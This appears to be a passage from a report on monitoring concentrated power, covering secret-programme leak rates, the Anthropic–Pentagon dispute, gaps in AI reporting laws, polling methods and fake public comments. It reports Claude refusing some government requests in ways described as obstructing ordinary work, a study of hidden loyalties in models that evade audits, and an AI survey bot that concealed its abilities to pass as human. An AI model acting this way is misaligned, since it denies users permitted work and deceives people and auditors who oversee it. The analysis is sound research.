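COINTELPRO is a useful test because no insider exposed it. If a thousand people knew enough to expose it, the lower leak rate gives a 6 per cent chance of an insider leak over its fifteen years, and the higher rate gives 96 per cent. The absence of an insider leak fits the lower rate much better, though the number of insiders is a guess. The FBI of that period chose its agents for loyalty and punished dissent, so insiders elsewhere may leak at a different rate.

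The formula counts only people who understand the secret. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building an atomic bomb, so they could not have revealed it. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders such as the Media burglars. A monitor can use it to judge which suspicions are plausible. A vast conspiracy that has supposedly lasted fifty years is very unlikely, but for a programme with a hundred insiders, the absence of leaks is almost no evidence of whether it exists.

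### What changes if AI does the work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in the 2025 Forethought report that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has restrained rulers. This would also make leaks less likely. If AI let 100 people run a surveillance programme that used to need 10,000, the ten-year chance of a leak would fall from 33 per cent to 0.4 per cent at Grimes's lower rate, and from near certainty to 21 per cent at the higher rate.

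Both calculations assume that each remaining person is as likely to leak as before. A leader could keep only the most loyal, which would lower the chance further. But each of the hundred would probably know far more of the programme than one clerk among thousands did, and could copy more of it. The Media burglars carried paper files away in suitcases, while Snowden could take a vast number of documents on small storage devices. The programme would still depend on technicians at data centres and staff at the company that supplied the model, some of whom might work out what it was doing. How much these effects offset the loss of insiders is unknown.

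An AI system might itself refuse an order. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court record in a dispute between the American defence department and Anthropic describes the company's model, Claude, refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. PJ Media is a partisan site, but it is describing evidence that both sides argued over. These refusals seem to have obstructed ordinary intelligence work and are not evidence that a model would recognise an abuse of power. A model's refusal is also a less lasting obstacle than a clerk's, because the developer can retrain the model.

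### What is public about classified government use of AI

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a mostly public memorandum on AI in national security, with a classified annex. A companion framework barred some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and required agencies to list their high-impact uses each year and report them within the government. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the defence department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order that had called for the memorandum, so a monitor should check whether agencies still keep the lists.

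The most detailed public evidence has come from the lawsuit over Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks and had a 200 million dollar contract with the defence department, now also called the Department of War. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), another partisan site's summary of the court record, the company's terms allowed weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

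Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. RedState adds that the dispute came to a head after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

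Each side has a serious argument. The department says commanders cannot rely on a tool that might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. It could add that a private company should not decide what an elected government may do, since that would also concentrate power. The argument for Anthropic is that officials are usually the first to judge whether their own actions are lawful. A secret court approved the bulk collection of telephone records for years before judges ruling in public found it unlawful. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power.

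The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. In August a federal judge in California called one version of the ban "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. The court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that training a model to refuse tasks counted as manipulating it.

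Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that the decision came first, "with rationales supplied after the fact". On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

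Outsiders know this much because a supplier objected and the dispute reached open court. A company that accepts "any lawful use" creates no such public record, so the lack of a dispute is not evidence that the government uses its models within narrow limits. A monitor can still ask each supplier, without requesting classified information, whether its contract rules out any uses, whether its staff can see how the government uses the model on classified networks, and whether it can withdraw the model if the government breaks the terms.

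## Finding AI capability that companies keep outside reporting rules

Even without a secrecy law, a company can lawfully keep a strong AI model hidden from the public, sometimes without meaning to, whenever no rule requires it to report the model. A monitor therefore has to know what the reporting rules don't cover.

### What developers must report

The main rules are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. All three identify the most powerful models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two states.

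| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue at which heavier duties begin | None | Over 500 million dollars, counting affiliates | Over 500 million dollars, counting affiliates |
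| First report on a new model | To the European Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | To the public, on release | To the public, on release |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered in some cases, unclear in others | Confidential risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
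| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate its training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. The company may then argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the leading models.

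The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also require developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. These developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Neither state requires the public report to include training compute, so readers can't check whether a model is above the compute threshold.

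Both state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's penalty for a first violation is at most 1 million dollars, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. The scandal of being caught in a lie would probably cost more, so a company with something to hide has good reason to stay outside the rules rather than be covered by them and lie.

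### Models that only the company uses

The EU duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product sold to others, or that affect people's rights. A model used only to help the company's researchers build the next model may meet neither condition.

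Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points to another uncertainty. The Act covers companies that "put into service" AI *systems*, but it doesn't directly apply that phrase to general-purpose *models*, so a company could argue that using such a model internally triggers no duty. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, with the duty to assess its risks applying throughout. The gap is therefore widest for a model that the company never means to sell.

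California and New York directly regulate companies' internal use of their AI models, but each company assesses its own models, and the public can't request the summaries of these assessments. Starting in 2028, New York will publish only an anonymised annual report, mainly about incidents.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property. The harm must come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. A model that gave a few executives an overwhelming advantage in lobbying or business strategy would not meet this definition. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. Even if every company complied, someone monitoring concentrated power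 would learn little about who controls the strongest models and what they use them for.

The definition of a serious incident is also narrow, and most kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. If a company's agents broke into another firm's computers and hurt nobody, the company would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

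Some delay between training and release is normal. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing. Under today's California law, the state might have received confidential summaries before the release, but OpenAI would not have had to tell the public anything about the model until then.

### How capability ends up outside the rules

A capability can fall outside in four main ways, and each has an innocent version.

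| Way | Deliberate version | Innocent version |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a threshold | A company cuts a planned training run to avoid reporting | The money or computer time runs out there |
| Improving a model by means the count omits | A company moves work into uncounted categories | Researchers find a cheaper way to get the same result |
| Using a stronger model internally | A company releases a weaker model and keeps the best for itself | Safety testing takes months |
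| Moving work to another entity or country | A company splits training between partners | A company builds where electricity is cheap |

The European Commission has the most detailed list of compute that companies need not count. It includes failed experiments, research that only teaches staff how to train more efficiently, and the training of a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a large model's outputs. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a parent that it never sells, and 8 × 10²⁴ on the smaller model, including generating the parent's outputs. The smaller model counts as 0.8 times the EU threshold, although producing it took 8.8 times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but only after someone noticed how capable it was.

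New York's legislators addressed this problem in the RAISE Act as first signed, which covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to legal commentary on JD Supra. The amended version, which takes effect in January, has no such clause. Both states do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improve a model after its original training. None of the three laws counts the compute a company uses to run a model, though letting it work longer on a problem or running a million copies at once can make it far more useful.

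Companies might also avoid some reporting rules by splitting a training run between them. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that one "person" used. Two related firms that each did half of a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might argue that neither qualified. New York closes this gap by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". In the EU, a contractor's work on the developer's behalf counts as the developer's, but an independent firm that modifies another company's model takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

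Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, license or host another developer's models are not frontier developers. This exempts ordinary businesses, but a bank or security contractor with exclusive use of an exceptionally capable model would also have no obligations under New York's law.

Moving servers abroad does not exempt a model sold in Europe from the AI Act, which applies wherever the company is based. It might keep an internal model outside reporting rules. The RAISE Act, for example, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

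A company with no customers can also fall outside the heavier duties. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at 32 billion dollars before it had a product. If such a company passed 10²⁶ operations with little revenue, it would have to report serious incidents to the two states, but not its safety framework or internal risks. Nothing suggests that Safe Superintelligence stayed small to avoid reporting.

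To judge whether a company avoided a reporting rule on purpose, a monitor can ask whether the company's decision would have made sense without the rule and whether it changed when the rule did. A company that cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 9.5 × 10²⁵ the month after a reporting law passed would need to explain the change. Intent affects how far to trust the company afterwards, but the public is equally uninformed either way.

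### Why GPT-5 could be stronger with less training

A threshold based on training compute can miss the strongest model even when nobody is trying to avoid it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 performed better on most tests, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimated in September that it had probably taken less compute to train.

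Epoch attributes the lower training compute of GPT-4.5's successor to a change of method. Until late 2024, developers used perhaps a hundred times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, than on the training that follows. New reinforcement learning techniques then made it worthwhile to use much more compute on the later stage. OpenAI could get results faster by applying these techniques to a smaller model than by building another giant one. A law with a compute threshold between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its stronger successor.

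This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. But a longer trend makes fixed compute thresholds less effective over time. In 2024 Epoch researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, an eighth as much. With their range of 5 to 14 months per halving, it could need anywhere from about a third to less than a twentieth of the original compute.

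The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and may adjust its threshold. Its guidelines rely on compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Dropping the threshold would remove that early warning, so it makes more sense to keep the threshold and also test what finished models can do.

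### Two precedents: Volkswagen and the banks

Volkswagen passed official emissions tests for years with software that detected tests from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, published a study that used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars had the software.

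The BMW's results showed that the instruments and the roads were not the problem. The researchers could also get the cars without Volkswagen's help. Outsiders can likewise test a released AI model in conditions its developer did not choose, but they have no such access to an unreleased one. Even access may not be enough for every purpose, since *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that hidden loyalties in models are hard to detect from outside.

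Banks have lawfully made themselves look smaller by cutting their borrowing just before it was measured. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators limited how much a bank could borrow relative to its capital, but in some countries banks had to meet the limit only on the last day of each quarter. The 2018 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, examined borrowing in the American repo market, where banks take very short loans secured on bonds. Large euro area banks cut this borrowing at the end of each quarter and raised it again afterwards. The cuts grew from about 35 billion dollars in early 2015, when banks began to disclose their ratio of capital to borrowing, to more than 145 billion.

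American and British banks, whose regulators used averages over the quarter, showed a weaker pattern. This is good evidence that the reporting date caused the dips, though the banks also differed in other ways. The BIS could see the dips because American money market funds, which lent the money, reported their own holdings.

AI rules also depend on particular moments, such as a release or the end of a quarter. A company that wanted to look weaker could finish its most ambitious internal work between reports. Following the example from banking, a regulator could ask the company to report the most capable model it used at any time in the period and the date staff first used it.

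### The bunching test

Economists use the bunching test, developed largely for taxes, to detect whether people arrange their affairs to stay on one side of a threshold. If a higher tax rate starts at a certain income and an unusual number of people earn slightly less than that, some are probably responding to the tax. The cluster of Chinese provinces reporting growth just above their targets is the same kind of evidence.

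Suppose a rule covers models above a certain training compute, and researchers know the compute of several hundred models. They fit a smooth trend to the number of models at compute levels far from the threshold, extend it across the threshold to estimate how many models to expect near it, and compare that estimate with the actual count.

| Compute as a share of the threshold | Models expected | Models found |
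|---|---|---|
| 85–90% | 44 | 45 |
| 90–95% | 42 | 41 |
| 95–100% | 40 | 70 |
| 100–105% | 38 | 16 |
| 105–110% | 36 | 28 |
| 110–115% | 34 | 34 |

There are 30 more models than expected just below the threshold and 30 fewer just above it, so it looks as if about 30 developers trimmed their models to avoid the rule. If the expected number just below the threshold is really 40, chance alone would produce 70 or more only about once in 90,000 tries.

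Bunching can still have innocent explanations, such as engineers liking round numbers and aiming for 10²⁶. A researcher can check whether the same bunching existed before the law passed.

The test doesn't work for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Suppose they train ten large models in a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Each has a 2.2 per cent chance of landing within 5 per cent below the 10²⁶ threshold, so there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one will do so by accident. A monitor that saw one model just below the threshold could not confidently conclude that a company had stopped there on purpose.

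Outsiders would not know the figures that precisely. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, they can't tell a model at 95 per cent of the threshold from one at 50 per cent. On the same assumptions, chance alone would put about three of the ten models between half the threshold and the threshold on average, and five or more there about 15 per cent of the time.

The rules also collect the wrong data for this test, because companies notify the Commission about models that pass the threshold, and bunching shows up among models below it. The Commission's AI Office could check for bunching by requesting technical documentation, including compute, from developers of most smaller general-purpose models. But there are so few companies that it would learn more by asking each one for its original training plan and the reasons for any change.

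### Estimating compute from outside

The Commission's guidelines give a formula that outsiders can use as well. Training compute is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve on average.

A monitor can estimate N from electricity. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers put xAI's Colossus site at 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts in March of that year, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. A site with 100 megawatts would then hold about 67,000 similar chips. The guidelines rate Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. If all the chips trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of their maximum, C would be about 2 × 10²⁶, twice the American threshold. If half the chips were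 serving customers and the run lasted 60 days, C would be about 0.7 × 10²⁶, and the company would not have to report to either state.

Outside estimates are therefore better at setting an upper limit. At the same efficiency, that site could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, too few to train a model that needs 10²⁷ operations. A company might still reach that total by combining several sites or renting chips.

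Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

- **Power and buildings.** Epoch uses satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment to estimate a data centre's capacity. These are hard to hide, but they don't show what the computers are doing. Epoch thought its 2025 supercomputer study covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.
- **Chip sales.** Nvidia reports its revenue, and Stead and Hobbs could use market data to show how few companies own most AI computing. But buyers can rent chips out or resell them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.
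- **Prices.** Large models cost more to run, so a price gives a hint of size. OpenAI charged 150 dollars for a million tokens, or pieces of words, written by GPT-4.5, and 10 dollars for GPT-5. However, companies also cut prices to win customers, and a model that nobody can buy has no price.

Even for well-documented models, the training compute estimates that Epoch labels "confident" may be off by a factor of about three either way. So a monitor can be fairly sure which side of the American threshold a model is on only if the estimate is below about 3 × 10²⁵ or above about 3 × 10²⁶.

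Even a correct total of a company's computing would not show what the company had produced with it. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about 7 billion dollars on computing in 2024, roughly 5 billion of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research money went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and for models outsiders never saw. Sudden growth in a company's research capacity without matching growth in its products or customers would be a good reason to ask what it is developing.

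### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores leading AI companies on a hundred questions about what they make public. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to disclose least about their training data, their training compute and how people used their models after release.

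The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall in scores overstates how much the same firms cut back on disclosure. But some companies' scores did fall a lot, such as Meta's, which went from 60 to 31. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true, and high scores don't identify the companies that matter most for concentrated power. IBM scored high but was not a leading frontier developer, and it is easier to be open about a model that gives its owner no unusual advantage.

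California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Illinois will add independent audits of compliance in 2027. New York is also funding a university centre that will test advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. None of these measures requires a company to tell the public how large a model is, when its staff began using it, or how much better it is than the model on sale. A monitor of concentrated power needs these facts most, and a developer could disclose them without revealing how it built the model. A monitor can ask every developer for them on the same day each quarter and publish which ones decline, since a refusal is more informative when competitors have answered.

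## Checking whether signs of public consent are real

A company that keeps its best model out of sight looks weaker than it is. Governments and firms also have reason to look more popular than they are, because people hesitate to challenge power that the public seems to support. A legislator may not want to vote against a president with 85 per cent approval, and a regulator can point to a million supportive letters to justify a decision it had already made. In Russia, observers often cite Vladimir Putin's high ratings as a source of legitimacy, according to Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*

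Elections have voter registers and counts that rivals can watch. Polls, petitions and letters to regulators have weaker safeguards, so a monitor has to check whether the people behind them exist and meant what they said.

### What fear does to an honest poll

A poll can be fairly worded and accurately recorded and still mislead, because some people misstate their views out of fear. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Even a small chance of punishment may cause it, and so may reluctance to disagree openly with everyone else.

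Preference falsification can also make support look more stable than it is. Suppose ten people privately oppose a ruler, but each will say so only after enough others have. One will speak without waiting for anyone, two will each wait for two others, and the remaining seven will wait for three others, four others and so on, up to nine. Only the first person speaks, and a poll finds 90 per cent support. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which prompts the next person to speak, and so on until all ten have. Expressed support falls from 90 per cent to zero because one person changed slightly. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the east European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

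### List experiments on Putin's approval

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. In January 2015 Frye and his colleagues had the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, survey about 1,600 people. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three plus Putin. Interviewers asked how many of the politicians each person supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him.

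The list method gives respondents privacy, but its estimate is less precise. It was uncertain by about ten percentage points, compared with about two for the direct question, because people's views of the other three politicians add noise.

The method can also overstate Putin's support. Someone who supports nobody on the longer list, which includes Putin, would reveal that he doesn't support Putin by answering "none", so he may say "one" instead. In the January survey, 37 per cent of those given this list answered "one". If all of them actually supported nobody on it, Putin's true support would be only 44 per cent. Frye and colleagues find this implausible, since it assumes that no Russian supported Putin without also supporting someone else on the list.

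The other problem, which the researchers call artificial deflation, is that people may undercount when a list is longer. They tested for it with a placebo, the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to lie about. In March 2015, 60 per cent said they supported him when asked directly, but the list method put his support at 51 per cent. The gap for Putin, between five and nine points, could therefore have come entirely from the method.

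In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiments after Russia had become more repressive. The table gives some of the results. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until 1982, Pavel Grudinin was the Communist candidate for president in 2018, and Alexei Navalny was the opposition leader the government jailed in January 2021.

| Politician and date | Support, asked directly | Support, from the list | Gap in points |
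|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) | 23 and 21 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

In 2021, list experiments about Putin alone would have suggested that most Russians did not support him. But the lists lowered estimated support for Castro and Brezhnev by as much, compared with direct questions. If fear explained these gaps, Russians would have to be hiding their views of a Cuban leader and a long-dead Soviet one, but not of Navalny. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they say they cannot be definitive.

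Navalny's result is still unexplained. Careless answers push every estimate towards 50 per cent, which would lower Putin's and raise Navalny's, but it would also raise Grudinin's, which fell from 30 per cent to 18. If the lists lower everyone's estimate, Navalny's true support was well above what people told interviewers.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, provided the method's faults stay the same. Putin's support rose by about 15 points on both measures between June 2021 and June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The rise could reflect critics dropping out, since participation fell from 54 to 43 per cent. But participation was almost as low in November 2020, when his direct rating was only 63 per cent.

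A monitor should give little weight to a list experiment without a placebo. Even a sound one only measures whether people are lying to the interviewer. It can't distinguish support people reached on their own from support state television produced.

### Automated survey respondents

Online surveys remove the interviewer, which may reduce fear, but the pollster knows less about who is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass as a person. He gave a commercial language model a prompt of about 500 words and, for each trial, an invented age, income, education, state and party. The program stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

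Survey firms catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood gave the program 20 such checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7 per cent of the time when he set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the American constitution.

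When he told the program to favour the Republicans, the share choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent. When he told it to favour the Democrats, that share fell to 1 per cent. In both cases the program still reported the party he had assigned to it.

When a race is close, a few fake answers can change which candidate leads a poll. If a candidate leads by one point in a poll of 1,600 people, she is ahead by 16 answers, so adding 17 fake answers for her rival would put the rival ahead. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader. Adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

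Westwood did not insert fake respondents into a real poll. An attacker would have to create accounts with a survey company and be invited to the right survey. He expects polls that recruit people from randomly chosen addresses to be largely immune. He had also built software that imitated human typing and mouse movements, but to save time he mostly generated the answers without it. The 99.8 per cent figure therefore measures the program's answers, not its behaviour on the page.

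Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue the first of these points in *Reply to Westwood*. They say that large survey companies track each member's identity, devices and past answers, and that nobody had shown an autonomous program could remain a member for long. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its writers works for Prolific, a survey company, and another has advised it, so both have an interest in reassuring customers. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but his article says he published the code for generating answers and withheld only the scripts for submitting them. Their main objection still holds, because Westwood showed that coherent answers no longer prove that a person gave them, but not that programs had corrupted any poll. The reply shows only that this evidence was missing.

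Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provided better evidence in October 2026 with *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched in person. Five tests separated the two groups well. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of these five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text, so the figures are not an exact count of AI agents.

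The most effective test looked at typing rhythm and pasting. This is consistent with *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), which found that detectors using only the answers did little better than chance when an AI agent with an assigned persona completed the whole survey.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. They conclude that such an agent couldn't make money, but someone who wants to move a poll has a different aim. At that price, the 97 fake respondents in Westwood's worst case would cost about $600. The attacker would still have to get the accounts accepted and learn the tests in advance, so pollsters have good reason to keep changing the tests.

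A monitor can now learn more about a poll's reliability from how the pollster recruited people than from the size of the sample. Sending interviewers to randomly chosen addresses keeps out programs that pose as respondents, but in a repressive country people also have the most reason to lie to an interviewer at their door.

### Eighteen million fake comments

American agencies must invite public comments before they change most rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of the net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. New York state investigators found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes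 how each side produced the fake comments.

| Who submitted them | Fake comments | Position | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Broadband for America, an industry group | 8.5 million | For repeal | Used real people's names without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Used software and made-up names |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Used fake names, many with foreign addresses |

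The industry group paid 4.2 million dollars, or about 50 cents a comment. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards. Instead they copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data that hackers had stolen and posted online. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three contractors agreed to pay 4.4 million dollars.

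None of this required a language model, but a model can cheaply write thousands of letters that are all worded differently. A search for repeated text, which easily catches identical letters, will no longer find them.

A count can be wrong even when the comments are genuine. In July 2026 the news service of the American Institute of Physics reported that a White House proposal to give political appointees more control over research grants had drawn 496,769 comments, about 50,000 of which the government had posted, as McKenzie (2026) wrote. But the official website let a person filing a comment state how many people it represented, and added that number to the total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test in which one submission raised another proposal's count from 310 to about a million. Its analysts concluded that the true total was probably close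 to the 50,000 already posted. Nobody has shown who inflated it, or whether they meant to. The government has since closed the loophole, according to Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*

The law requires agencies to consider the arguments in public comments, but they don't have to consider how many comments arrive. An agency can therefore judge an argument on its merits even if it can't tell who sent it. But a monitor who wants to know whether the public agrees needs to know who sent the comments, because the evidence is how many people agree.

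A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would make agencies verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. This might have stopped the student's software, but it would not stop a contractor's employee from typing in somebody else's name. Restricting bulk submissions can also hinder genuine groups. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the government disabled a tool that let advocacy groups pass on comments they had collected on their own sites.

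### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, rejected two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises its advocacy platform as AI-powered. An agenda item usually attracts fewer than half a dozen comments.

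According to the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, the district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said this was too few responses to support a conclusion.

After the article appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the campaign had not used AI to write the letters, though other campaigns were using the tool. He suggested the three people might have forgotten, and said his company had approached more than half a million people in the region. He declined to explain how it had found them or how the messages were produced, citing confidentiality agreements.

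The public evidence shows that the emails came through a platform with AI features and that three people denied sending the ones in their names. It doesn't show that AI wrote any of the emails or that most of them were false. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the flood of emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the campaign's organiser says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. He did not say who had paid for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules, but that doesn't show that the owner paid.

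Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air regulator, later wrote in the Los Angeles Times that "a majority of respondents" had denied sending the comments. The majority was three people out of five. With so few answers, the share of false comments among people who would reply could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Nichols also cites a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents said that somebody had forged emails in their names. Those denials are much stronger evidence, because they came from a few dozen emails, while the three came from 20,000 comments.

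### Calling back a random sample

The district could have learned far more by contacting more people and following up with those who did not reply. The check works whether a person or a machine wrote the comment, because it relies on the supposed sender's answer.

1. Draw names at random from the complete list of comments. If they came through several platforms, sample each one separately.
2. Find each person through a source other than the comment, such as the electoral roll. Whoever invented a sender could also have supplied an email address and could answer from it. Count people who can't be found separately, since some of them may not exist.
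3. Ask what they remember before showing them the text. Then ask whether they wrote it, or allowed anyone to send it for them.
4. Try the silent ones again by telephone, post or a visit.
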